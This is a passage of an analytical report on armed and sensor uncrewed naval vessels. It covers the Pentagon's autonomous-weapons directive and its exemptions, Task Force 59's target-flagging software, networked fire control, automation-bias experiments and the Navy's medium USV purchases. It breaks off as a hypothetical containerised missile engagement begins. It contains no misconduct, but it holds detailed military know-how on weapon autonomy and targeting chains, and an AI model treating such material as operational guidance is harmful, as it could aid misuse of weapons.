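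In the first review, the officials check whether the design leaves room for human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review. In the second, they look for evidence that operators are trained, that tests were realistic, and that engineers can quickly reprogram the software if the weapon behaves in unintended ways. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, or the enemy's likely countermeasures, change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

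The policy exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases and platforms with people on board;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as some jammers do.

The third exemption, which was not in the 2012 version, allows a gun that automatically defends a USV to enter service without senior review, provided that an operator supervises it and its targets are "materiel", meaning equipment and not people. This exemption is looser in one respect than the one for crewed ships, which covers automatic weapons only for local defence against attacks that are time-critical or that threaten to overwhelm the ship by numbers. Neither the paragraph on uncrewed vessels nor the matching box in the directive's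 flow chart includes that condition.

Read literally, this would exempt a USV's gun from senior review even if it fired automatically at a slow boat that an operator had ten minutes to look at. That seems backwards, because the best reason for automatic fire aboard a crewed warship is that hundreds of sailors may die if it comes too late, and nobody dies when a USV sinks. A navy might answer that the vessel could be carrying missiles it cannot let an enemy capture. But the exemption covers only materiel targets, so it would not help much against boarders. It may well cover the boat that brings them, because the directive takes its definition of materiel from the Pentagon's general dictionary, where the word has traditionally included ships and aircraft, whether or not anyone is inside.

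The exemption also requires supervision, which depends on the link to the USV. The Department of Defense defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed to let operators step in and end an attack before it does unacceptable damage. Operators cannot do this if an enemy jams the link, and the directive is unclear on whether the exemption still holds then. The stricter reading, that it does not, is more convincing than the reading that only the design counts, because the directive also forbids regional commanders to use weapons outside the exemptions without specific approval, and a gun that nobody can stop is not supervised in any ordinary sense.

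The 2012 version required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they would not select new targets if communications failed. The 2023 text omits this requirement. The practical effect may be small, since a weapon that selected new targets after losing its link would count as autonomous and would normally need senior review anyway. But the old wording gave engineers designing a robotic missile ship an explicit prohibition.

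None of the exemptions covers an uncrewed vessel that selects ships to attack, so such a vessel would need both reviews or a waiver. Exempt weapons must still undergo testing and legal review.

The 2023 revision was the first major update since 2012, according to *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) by Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the original. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the text grew from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, the flow chart and a working group to help with reviews, but set no major new limits on what the Pentagon may develop. Many readers nevertheless thought the revision tightened the rules. Experts told Breaking Defense that it turned a vague review into a procedure officials could follow. That could make autonomous weapons both safer and easier to approve.

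### The revision ordered for September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 again and ordered a review every year after that.

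The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised version by early December. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026), a draft dated 3 November, still quotes the 2023 definition as the Pentagon's. The department may have changed the policy without publishing it. A 2023 law requires it to notify the defence committees in Congress of any change within 30 days, but not to tell the public. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the only one outsiders can use to judge an armed USV.

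The memorandum suggests where the policy may go. It calls for AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. A human on the loop would meet that standard. The White House did not say whether the phrase about appropriate human judgment should stay.

The Pentagon went further in its targeting doctrine, which it revised without announcement in April 2026. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a new chapter that predicts a move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also says that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems, and it warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. These forecasts do not authorise any weapon, and the directive's reviews would still apply.

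A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI "technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets". Under the directive's definition, Phalanx and other US weapons have been able to do this for decades. The official's statement can be true only because those weapons run on fixed rules, which few people would call AI.

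### What counts as autonomous

This confusion was central to the 2026 debate. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the directive's definitions need an update because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

Lundgren and Wood think the usual definition of an autonomous weapon is a sound starting point but too broad to be much use alone. It covers radar-hunting missiles, missile defences and landmines, and on a literal reading even a trained combat dog. They propose a base definition to which people add whatever features matter for the system they are considering. They also think the definition that government experts at the United Nations agreed on in 2026 is too broad.

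A narrow definition can instead exclude too much. In 2017 Britain's defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that can understand "higher-level intent and direction", and then declared that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood see a political aim behind this wording. The ministry has since softened it. Neither Harpy nor CAPTOR would have met the 2017 definition, so a navy could have bought either and still made the same declaration.

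The term "military AI" covers systems that pose quite different problems. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes software that recommends targets, software that takes over for the last part of an attack, and weapons that are autonomous throughout. The distinction is useful at sea because a missile that loses its link and carries on towards the ship a TAO selected is still attacking a target chosen by a human, whereas a USV that loses its link and looks for another ship is not.

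Software that recommends targets falls outside the directive, which covers only weapon systems. If a program labels a contact hostile and the TAO fires, the missile counts as semi-autonomous however little the officer knew. The directive requires rigorous testing of any weapon that contains AI but leaves the detailed guidance to other offices, so NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* is only partly right in reporting that the directive does not cover how the military uses AI or lay down specific protocols for testing it.

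Those offices have fallen behind. The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's Responsible AI strategy, but the Government Accountability Office found that 29 of the strategy's 64 efforts were still incomplete in April 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the division in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February, and that its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Reviewers therefore have to check weapons against an unfinished programme, though this does not show that any weapon skipped a review.

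The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, was also partly about definitions. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described such weapons as ones that take people out of the loop entirely. The directive has no such category, and its definition of autonomous weapons includes those that a person supervises and can override. A supervised gun on a USV would therefore be autonomous in the Pentagon's terms but perhaps not fully autonomous in Anthropic's, at least until jamming cut its link to the supervisor.

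The June memorandum reduced what a company can do about such a disagreement. Agencies must ensure that no supplier can disable an AI system on which the armed forces depend. *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) also reports this provision. A supplier can still refuse a contract, but once its software is in service, it can no longer enforce its own idea of "fully autonomous" by switching the software off. The remaining limits are the law and the Pentagon's policy.

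### Is an armed drone ship only a reusable missile?

Supporters of armed USVs can cite all these weapons to argue that nothing new is happening. Navies have used uncrewed machines that find and sink ships for half a century, and on this view a drone ship is a missile that returns if it finds no target.

The comparison holds when a person selects every target. In that case the USV is a floating launcher, and its missiles are no more autonomous than the same missiles aboard a destroyer. The comparison also holds fairly well for a one-way attack boat, an explosive-filled USV that destroys itself when it hits its target. It fails when the vessel searches for targets itself.

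| | Missile from the example above | USV that selects its own targets |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 30 minutes | Weeks |
| Area | Up to 490 square nautical miles | About 196,000 square nautical miles at any moment, if it carries the same missiles |
| Recall | Usually impossible | Possible while the link works |
| Targets | One | As many as it has missiles |

A 30-day patrol lasts 1,440 times as long as the missile's flight, so the commander can foresee far less about which ships the USV will meet. After one day at 25 knots, a warship may be anywhere within 600 nautical miles of its last known position, so the USV would have to find and identify it again.

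The area in the table is that of a circle around the vessel with a radius of 250 nautical miles, the missile's range. It is 400 times the area in which the single missile might search for its target, and it moves with the vessel. A navy could confine the USV to a small patch of water, but the vessel's missiles would still reach far beyond that patch unless a separate rule limited them.

A crew can recall a USV, but can do nothing more once a Harpoon is in the air. A USV can also wait, move closer, send back a picture and request instructions. Its fuel does not run out in half an hour, so it does not have to attack before then. But a missile that finds no target soon falls into the sea, which ends the danger from the commander's mistake, while a USV that has lost contact with its operators remains armed.

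A mistake can do more harm when a weapon can attack more than one target. The Harpoon that hit the Jagvivek could not hit a second ship. If a robotic warship's software mistakes one kind of merchant vessel for a warship, it may repeat the error each time it encounters one, and a robotic warship with a full magazine could sink several before anyone ashore understood the reports.

Much therefore depends on when a weapon counts as activated, because the directive's definition covers a weapon that selects and engages targets "once activated". A missile is activated at launch, but a USV could count as activated when it leaves port, when an operator unlocks its weapons, or when it fires. To make the comparison with a missile fair, a navy could unlock the USV's weapons for half an hour and for one small area, and have them lock again unless a person renewed the order. That period would determine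 how long the vessel stayed armed under jamming and how old its orders could become.

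## Sensor drones that find targets for crewed ships: Task Force 59

Most of the uncrewed boats the US Navy has operated in the Middle East carry cameras and radars instead of missiles. They still affect human control, because the boats and the software behind them largely determine which ships a commander hears about and what the commander knows about each one.

The Navy created Task Force 59 in Bahrain on 9 September 2021 to bring uncrewed vessels and artificial intelligence into its operations in the region. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, then commander of the Fifth Fleet, said the first of its two aims was better awareness of activity at sea (Franklin, 2021, *U.S. 5th Fleet Launches New Task Force to Integrate Unmanned Systems*).

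### What the boats send ashore

The task force began operating the Saildrone Explorer in the Gulf in January 2022, according to the U.S. Navy's *NAVCENT Expands Unmanned Integration, Operates Saildrone in Arabian Gulf* (2022). The Explorer is a wind-driven boat about seven metres long, with solar-powered sensors. The Navy leased its boats from their makers but controlled their missions, Military Times (2022) reported. One group travelled 2,000 miles in 200 days, from the Gulf of Aqaba to the southern end of the Red Sea. Such boats can watch a stretch of water for months, but at ten miles a day they are too slow to chase anything or to escape, and Iran seized Saildrones twice in 2022. By January 2023 the task force had operated its boats for more than 30,000 hours, according to DefenseScoop (2023).

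In DefenseScoop's *How US Central Command's task forces are shaping the future*, Fifth Fleet spokesman Commander Tim Hawkins described how images from the boats reach a person. A boat sends images or video to an operations centre, usually ashore, over a mesh network, in which boats and stations relay one another's data. Software there recognises ships and other objects in the images and compares their movements with a "pattern of life", a statistical picture of normal traffic for that place, season and time of day, built from the boats' data and online information. When a contact departs from the pattern, a sailor on watch receives the images and decides what to do next. One operator oversees several boats.

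The Navy needs the software because of the volume of ship traffic. Cooper told reporters in October 2022 that about 8,000 ships were under way in the Gulf and that no human could pick out the unusual ones. By 2023 the sensors had collected around 40 million images, which would take one person about 463 days to view at one second each without a break.

Cooper called the software "pretty accurate", but even very accurate software can produce mostly false alarms when the ships it is looking for are rare. If eight of the 8,000 ships were smuggling weapons, and the software flagged 90% of smugglers and 1% of other ships, it would flag about seven smugglers and 80 other ships.

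| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 8 smugglers | 7 | 1 |
| 7,992 other ships | 80 | 7,912 |

Only about one flag in twelve is right, but the flags still help the watch team a great deal, because it can examine 87 ships and could never have examined 8,000. A flag means only that a ship is behaving unusually, and a fishing boat with engine trouble does that too. The smuggler that the software missed is among the 7,913 ships that nobody has a particular reason to look at, and a smuggler who knows how normal traffic moves can try to blend in with it.

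Jamming means fewer images can be sent. When a link can carry little data, Hawkins said, the software has to run aboard the boats and choose which images to send. The Navy practised this in an exercise in early 2023 and said it wanted more progress. A sailor who doubts a flag can look through the other pictures only if the link is good. Otherwise they stay on the boat, and the sailor cannot know whether one of them would have changed the assessment.

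In October 2023 the Fifth Fleet announced that it had also used 12 kinds of uncrewed platform, alongside crewed forces, to follow Iranian naval vessels around the Strait of Hormuz for several days. The fleet did not say which platforms it used, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The task force has mainly collected data, according to AGSI's *Emerging Technologies and U.S. Military Power in the Gulf*. But in June 2026 one of its boats helped to rescue two crew members of a downed army helicopter, and in July three of its boats attacked an Iranian naval base.

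### Southern Spear and the boats in the Caribbean

In January 2025 the Navy's Fourth Fleet announced a similar deployment, Operation Southern Spear, to help detect and monitor smuggling in Latin American waters. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the fleet planned to use 20 Saildrone Voyagers, which are larger than the Explorer. The drones have since operated in the central Caribbean and the eastern Pacific.

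On 16 October 2025, a drone found and tracked a boat that a US counter-narcotics task force had designated as a target of interest, and a Navy ship then intercepted it and seized cocaine worth $81 million. *Navy's unmanned vessels key to $81 million cocaine seizure in Caribbean* (Williams, 2026), the Navy's account, is unclear about who or what identified the boat, the step that matters most for human control. It first credits the drone, but then quotes the fleet's commander, Rear Admiral Carlos Sardiello, as saying that the team on the watch floor identified the boat. Both could be true if software matched the boat to a description and sailors confirmed the match. In that case, it would matter whether the sailors examined the pictures before or after they learned the software's result.

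In September 2025 US forces also began lethal strikes on boats in these waters that they suspected of carrying drugs, and in November the Pentagon named its wider campaign there Southern Spear. The shared name does not show that the surveillance drones find boats for the strikes, and Williams's article provides no evidence that they do. It describes the seizure and plans to add interceptor boats, aircraft and high-altitude balloons in 2026, but does not mention the strikes. It also does not say who else receives the drones' data, so it does not rule out a link.

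### How a ship fires at something it cannot see

Warships have been able to fire using another platform's data since the 1990s. The US Navy does this with the Cooperative Engagement Capability, now part of Aegis. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), a paper from the Johns Hopkins laboratory that conceived it, explains how the system works against aircraft and missiles.

1. A radar on one ship or aircraft detects a target and sends its measurements of range, bearing and elevation to the others. Ordinary data links exchange finished tracks, but this one carries the measurements themselves, fast enough to guide a missile.
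2. A processor on each ship aligns these measurements with the ship's own, a process called gridlock. Without it, small errors in each ship's position and heading would make one aircraft appear in two places.
3. The processor combines the measurements into a single track and gives more weight to the more accurate sensors.
4. It classifies the target from its friend-or-foe replies and from rules about its speed and its position relative to borders and airways. An operator enters these rules at a console on the ship that controls the network, and every other ship applies them.
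5. If the target meets a ship's own criteria for a threat, that ship points its radar at the expected position to look for it.
6. If the radar still cannot detect the target, the ship can launch a missile anyway and steer it with the other platform's data. The Navy calls this "engage on remote".

The Standard Missile-2 needs a ship's radar beam to light up the target in the last seconds of flight, and the ship can also aim that beam using remote data. The newer SM-6 carries its own radar and doesn't need the beam.

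The third step explains why a combined track can be better than any single radar's. Suppose one radar puts an aircraft 20.0 km away with a typical error of 100 metres, and another puts it 20.1 km away with a typical error of 50 metres. A standard method weights each measurement by one over the square of its error, so the second counts four times as much:

(1 × 20.0 + 4 × 20.1) ÷ 5 = 20.08 km.

If the two errors are independent, the typical error of the result is about 45 metres, which is smaller than either radar's alone.

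Data from another ship also gives the crew more time to respond. Against a sea-skimming missile flying at 300 metres a second, a ship's own radar gives about 86 seconds' warning. A similar ship 20 km closer to the attacker would detect the missile 20 km further out, which adds 67 seconds. The captain can use that extra time only by trusting the other ship's data without waiting for their own radar to confirm the target. *Tactical Decision Aid for CEC Engage on Remote* (Duhon, 2002) describes a planning tool that shows a commander how to position up to eight Aegis cruisers so that they can fire using each other's data.

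### Where identification errors enter

Better measurements of position do not settle what the target is. A track may be accurate to 45 metres and carry the wrong label.

The processor can make matching errors when it decides which measurements and friend-or-foe replies belong to the same object. If it attaches a reply to the wrong track, a friendly jet may appear without one, and an enemy aircraft nearby may appear to be friendly. Matching was among the faults on the Gettysburg, whose identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average, according to an account cited in Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) reported that the operators who were unaware of the fault had taken over the watch while the jets were returning. These accounts do not suggest that the cruiser fired on a track it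 could not detect itself, so they are evidence about sharing identification data rather than about engage on remote.

A mistake in the shared rules can affect every ship. In 1988 the frigate Sides and the Vincennes reached different conclusions about the same airliner. If both had applied a rule that labelled low aircraft from Bandar Abbas as hostile, both would have shown that label. Their agreement would have added no evidence, but a captain could easily have taken it as confirmation. Shared measurements correct some errors that begin on a single ship, such as a lost track, so the network probably reduces isolated mistakes while making those shared across ships more dangerous.

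Operators may also fail to notice where a track comes from. The Johns Hopkins engineers described remote engagement as "essentially transparent" to the people at the consoles, and listed as an advantage that no ship needed an extra operator. A display can show which sensors contribute to a track, but only if somebody opens it.

Cooperative Engagement deals with air targets, while a Saildrone photographs ships. But a commander who fires an anti-ship missile at a vessel that only a drone has found depends on remote identification in the same way. The missile must also search a larger area as the drone's sighting gets older.

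### When people follow wrong advice

Experiments can partly answer whether a person's approval corrects a machine's mistakes. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds for each.

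After answering, participants usually received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right. Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice.

People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 25% for people in the middle of the range of AI knowledge and experience, compared with 20% for those with the least and 16% for those with the most. People who were good at the task also relied on the AI less. Those who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

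A switch could be right, because some of the advice was correct. The participants also had good reason to want help, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing. Horowitz and Kahn argued that the results should apply to the military because there was no reason to expect the public to differ from the people who do such work.

Their later study with a third researcher, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), casts doubt on that assumption. In May 2025 they gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the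 civilians. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

The cadets also changed their answer nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Responding to the description this way is useful if it is accurate.

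Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44% and 45% of trials. These figures need caution because they seem to include trials in which the advice agreed with the answer the cadet had already given. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so about 524 trials should have had AI advice, which is close to the published total of 516. If so, a cadet who was right, received correct advice and changed nothing would count as having rejected it.

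The same paper cites the Vincennes as a case of people distrusting a machine, and states that Aegis correctly identified the airliner as civilian. The Pentagon's investigation does not support this. Aegis supplied correct measurements, but it did not automatically identify the plane as an airliner, so the crew had no such identification to reject.

### From a survey to a watch team

The cadet study suggests that results from the general public overstate how readily trained people follow bad advice, but it cannot show that training caused the difference. Cadets answered 77% of the practice rounds correctly, compared with 52% for the civilians, and scored higher on knowledge of AI. The researchers could adjust for such differences only as far as they measured them. The civilians also took part in 2022, when fewer people had used AI tools, and the cadets took part three years later.

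Neither group resembles a watch team in combat. The cadets were students of about 22 who volunteered, for a small course credit, to take a survey that lasted a median of 12 minutes. They were not under fire, had no senior officer waiting for an answer, and had not been awake for most of the night. Kahn and colleagues call for tests with experienced officers, sergeants and members of other services.

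The experiment probably understates the problem at sea for two reasons. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas Task Force 59's software first chooses which ships a sailor looks at. The experiment also tested only whether people follow wrong advice. It could not test whether they fail to act when a machine gives no warning, which is the error a filter makes most likely because sailors receive no advice to question about ships the software never flagged.

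Better software may not solve this. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more such errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Sailors who find that eleven flags in twelve are wrong will keep checking. If an improved version is right 99 times in 100, checking will seem like wasted effort, and sailors may miss the one error. Less accurate software still isn't preferable, because people would have far more errors to catch.

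Trained crews have followed faulty systems in war. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in automated tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings. More cautious operators might not have changed that practice. Other research by Paul Lushenko and others, summarised by Kahn and colleagues, finds that military groups trust AI in theory but hold conservative views about how to use and supervise it. This research includes a 2025 experiment on trust in the US military. These attitudes are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than how people behave when they have only seconds to act.

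### More time to look, less to check

A drone can give a commander who has time and a working link much better information for a decision. The captain of the Vincennes had less than four minutes to judge a symbol on a screen, whereas a captain whose drones have followed a vessel for three days can know where it came from, whether it stopped to fish and who is on deck. Because the drone has no crew aboard, a captain can also send it closer than he or she would send a helicopter and have it wait there.

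But software reduces three days of video to a few images and a label before the captain sees it, and the more the drones collect, the more the software has to leave out. The result is better than a distant radar echo only if the crew can question it by asking for the original video, moving the drone to another angle or sending a second one. According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that the best remedies for automation bias make people engage critically with a system's output and verify it independently. Drones make this easier in peacetime, but it becomes much harder under jamming, when the software aboard also selects what to send.

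A navy could make the filter easier to check. Boats could store everything they record and, whenever the link allows, send a random sample of what the software rejected so that sailors could estimate how much it misses. The display could automatically show the age and source of each identification. These measures would suit a slow search for ships but would not help much with a missile 90 seconds away.

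In the October 2025 drug seizure, the strongest check came after the drone had done its work, when a Navy ship reached the boat and the ship's crew could see what was aboard. If the identification had been wrong, the boat would probably have been delayed and the ship would have made a wasted trip. A commander who fires a missile based on the same pictures does so before anyone can look inside the boat.

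## Uncrewed missile ships in the US fleet: from Ranger to Seahawk

A captain who fires at a ship that only a drone has seen normally launches the missile from a crewed ship, but the US Navy wants to launch some missiles from uncrewed vessels. It did so in a test in September 2021 and has since ordered 30 vessels that could carry launchers in shipping containers, though none has arrived yet. Only one uncrewed vessel of this size has deployed with a carrier strike group, in autumn 2026, and its builder delivered it without weapons.

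### From a submarine tracker to a missile test

The oldest vessel in the programme, Sea Hunter, was originally designed to follow submarines. DARPA launched the slender trimaran, which is about 40 metres long, in 2016. It could trail a quiet submarine for weeks without a crew. In 2017 the Navy hired the defence company Leidos to build an improved version, Seahawk. The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* reports that Leidos kept the hull form but reworked the systems so that people would rarely need to touch them. The company said all the machinery could run for months without maintenance.

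A separate Pentagon programme, Ghost Fleet Overlord, converted commercial supply vessels to steer themselves. In early September 2021 one of them, Ranger, fired an SM-6 missile from a modular launcher on its deck. The SM-6 is mainly an interceptor for aircraft and missiles but can also hit ships.

The test showed that a missile could be launched from the deck of such a vessel. It is much weaker evidence about the earlier steps of an attack, because a missile launches the same way no matter who chose the target or how old the information about its position is. A planned test also has no enemy trying to jam the order to fire. In October 2023 the Navy fired another SM-6 from a container, this time at a surface target, but the launching ship, the Savannah, had a crew.

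*US Navy unmanned surface vessel fleet to grow sevenfold in Indo-Pacific* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Sea Hunter, Seahawk, Ranger and Mariner, another Overlord vessel, have spent five months together in the Indo-Pacific. By April 2024 Rear Admiral Kevin Smith, then head of the Navy's drone programmes, wanted such vessels to get "beyond surveillance". *How US Navy experiments could get drones beyond spying and into battle* (Defense News, 2024) reports that he planned a study of payloads that would make medium USVs part of the engagement chain.

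### A missile magazine becomes a shipping container

The Navy originally planned to put sensors and missiles on different types of vessel. Medium USVs would mainly carry sensors. Large USVs would displace 1,000 to 2,000 tonnes and have 16 to 32 vertical launch tubes, which a crewed ship could use as an extra magazine. The Navy requested $434.1 million for fiscal year 2022 to develop both types and a large uncrewed submarine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles* (2021). Members of Congress questioned whether the engines could run unattended for an ocean crossing and whether the software was ready.

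In 2025 the Navy merged the two types into the Modular Attack Surface Craft (MASC), which would carry its equipment in containers. The likely weapon was the Mk 70, a container with four launch tubes that can fire SM-6s and Tomahawk cruise missiles. The Congressional Research Service records differing Navy accounts of what MASC was for. The command that buys ships listed attacks on ships and strike missions. The budget submission for fiscal year 2026 instead listed surveillance, targeting, interference with enemy surveillance, and information operations for the first version, so under that plan it would have helped other ships to fire.

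Containers make it easier to change what a vessel does. Rear Admiral Derek Trinque, the Navy's director of surface warfare, told senators in April 2026 that the vessels could meet "relatively modest requirements" while the equipment in the containers might be far more advanced (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, 2026). A vessel could carry cameras in spring and missiles by summer. Operating the cameras well would not show that its crew, ashore or on another ship, could control the missiles.

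An enemy who sees two closed containers on a deck cannot easily tell whether they hold missiles or spare parts, and may treat every such vessel as armed. The Congressional Research Service lists miscalculation and escalation at sea among the issues Congress may want to examine.

The Navy cancelled MASC on 26 March 2026, before buying any vessels. Rebecca Gassler, then in charge of the Navy's robotic systems, told reporters that MASC was a "prototyping effort" and that companies already had vessels mature enough to test and put into production, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy nixes MASC program, unveils new MUSV ‘marketplace’ amid Golden Fleet push*. Military Times' *2 defense tech companies sue US Navy after losing out* (2026) reports that she also described MASC as a response to one specific mission, whereas its replacement would cover many. The replacement is a "marketplace" of medium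 USVs, in which companies pay for much of the development and compete for orders by demonstrating vessels at sea.

The new approach may also change who operates the vessels. In their written testimony to the Senate, *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, the officials Gassler and Trinque (2026) said the Navy was exploring vessels that contractors would operate and in some cases own. They did not propose that contractors should fire weapons. But if a company's employees steer a vessel while a naval officer controls its missiles, the Navy must decide who is responsible for an attack that goes wrong because the vessel was in the wrong place. Civilians also lose their legal protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and steering a missile vessel into range might well count as direct participation.

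### Thirty vessels and a 26-hour test

In its March solicitation, the Navy asked for a vessel that could travel 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots in moderate seas with 25 tonnes on deck, according to Military Times' *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M* (2026). Collins adds in *All About the Navy's MUSV* (2026) that the Navy wanted room for at least two 40-foot containers.

If both containers held a Mk 70, the vessel would carry eight missiles, between a quarter and a half of the number planned for a Large USV. Thirty such vessels would carry 240 missiles, enough to fill the launch tubes of two and a half destroyers with 96 tubes each. That total is an upper limit for two-container vessels, because some will carry sensors instead. Weight may reduce the number further. Eight SM-6s weigh about 12 tonnes without their launchers and containers, so a fully armed vessel might not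 reach the required speed or range.

Twenty-five companies applied, and on 29 May the U.S. Navy (2026) chose seven for sea trials: Sea Machines, Leidos, Saronic Technologies, Galliano Marine Services, PacMar Technologies, Birdon and Huntington Ingalls Industries. It promised $15 million to each company whose vessel passed. The vessels had to run for about 26 hours and more than 360 nautical miles with a single input from a control station, according to The Vanguard USA's *Navy to buy 30 medium uncrewed surface vessels for $1.2B*. Birdon did not meet the requirements. Galliano, Huntington Ingalls and Saronic each won an order for ten vessels.

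The trial was a useful test of navigation, especially after accidents in the Navy's small-boat tests the year before. But the vessel covered 360 miles in 26 hours, about 7% of a 5,000-mile Pacific crossing, at an average of about 14 knots, well below the 25 knots in the solicitation. The 720-hour engine test that Congress requires is nearly 28 times as long. The capabilities the Navy listed for the trial also concern finding a safe course and staying at sea, and have little to do with control of weapons. One command in 26 hours is a good result for a vessel with cameras, but a missile vessel will need at least one human decision for every target.

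For a second round of trials, Christopher Miller, who took over after the Navy dismissed Gassler in August, dropped the requirements for high speed and refuelling at sea so that more companies could compete. Slower vessels that must return to port for fuel would struggle to keep up with a carrier group. They would probably spend more time far from a crewed ship, where they depend most on long-distance communications.

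The total number the Navy wants is less certain than the 30 on order. The Congressional Research Service wrote in January 2026, when MASC was still active, that Navy plans pointed to as many as several dozen. The National Law Review's *Can You Protest an Other Transaction?* reports that a federal judge cited a target of 39 medium USVs by fiscal year 2027. ExecutiveGov's *Top 5 UUV and USV Use Cases at the Navy* gives 47, from a shipbuilding plan that extends to 2031.

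The same judge, Philip Hadji, ordered the Navy to reconsider Saildrone, whose boats Task Force 59 uses, after the company sued over its exclusion from the trials. In an opinion issued on 30 October and made public on 4 November, Hadji found that the Navy had treated Saildrone unfairly. It had eliminated the company because a summary sheet gave loaded weights above the design's stated maximum, but had let Sea Machines through with a similar discrepancy. The Vanguard USA's *Court orders Navy to reevaluate Saildrone MUSV bid* reports that the Navy has 60 days to re-evaluate the bid, and until then may commit no more than $1.5 billion of the programme's $2.1 billion to production. The 30 vessels on order cost about $1.2 billion, so the ruling does not stop them. Blue Water Autonomy also sued, but lost.

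### Seahawk joins a carrier strike group

Seahawk, the vessel that sailed with the Theodore Roosevelt, predates all of these orders. The Navy moved it from experimental use to the operational fleet on 14 April 2026, according to OKdiario's *Primera vez, según Leidos*, and in September published pictures of it practising refuelling behind the destroyer Chafee. The acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, did not name the vessel when he announced the deployment in October, but Leidos had already named it in a press release on 8 September. A person familiar with the ship also identified it to Bloomberg, whose report The Straits Times published as *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first*.

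The carrier group was the first to deploy with an uncrewed vessel too big for another ship to carry. Bloomberg reported that the group left San Diego for the Middle East in late September, but The Maritime Executive gives the date as 8 October.

On the public evidence, Seahawk is more likely to be finding targets for crewed ships than firing at targets itself. Cao's remark about "more guns" does not show that it is armed. When Leidos delivered it in 2021, it was meant to carry surveillance equipment and a sonar for tracking submarines. The Navy has not released details of its current equipment, and Leidos does not claim that it carries weapons. Seahawk is also small for a missile ship. It displaces 145 tonnes, and the 25-tonne payload the Navy wants its new vessels to carry would be about a sixth of that. The Navy could still have added a gun or a small missile launcher since 2021.

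Seahawk can steer around areas its operators have marked off limits and switch to another communications path if its main link fails, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities*. In a test, it also followed a commanded route without GPS. These are the manufacturer's claims about safe navigation. These capabilities would also help an armed vessel, since the people firing a missile need to know where its launcher is.

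Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, has been more cautious than Cao. In October he said that concepts for deploying uncrewed forces were still too fragile for the fleet to fully mix crewed and uncrewed ships, according to Defense Daily's *CNO Downplays Near Term Unmanned Hybrid Fleet*.

### One shot from a container

Gassler and Trinque did not describe the steps of a containerised launch in their testimony, so the following engagement is hypothetical. A destroyer is working with an uncrewed vessel that carries four anti-ship Tomahawks and is 40 nautical miles away. The destroyer has launched a drone that flies at 3,000 metres.

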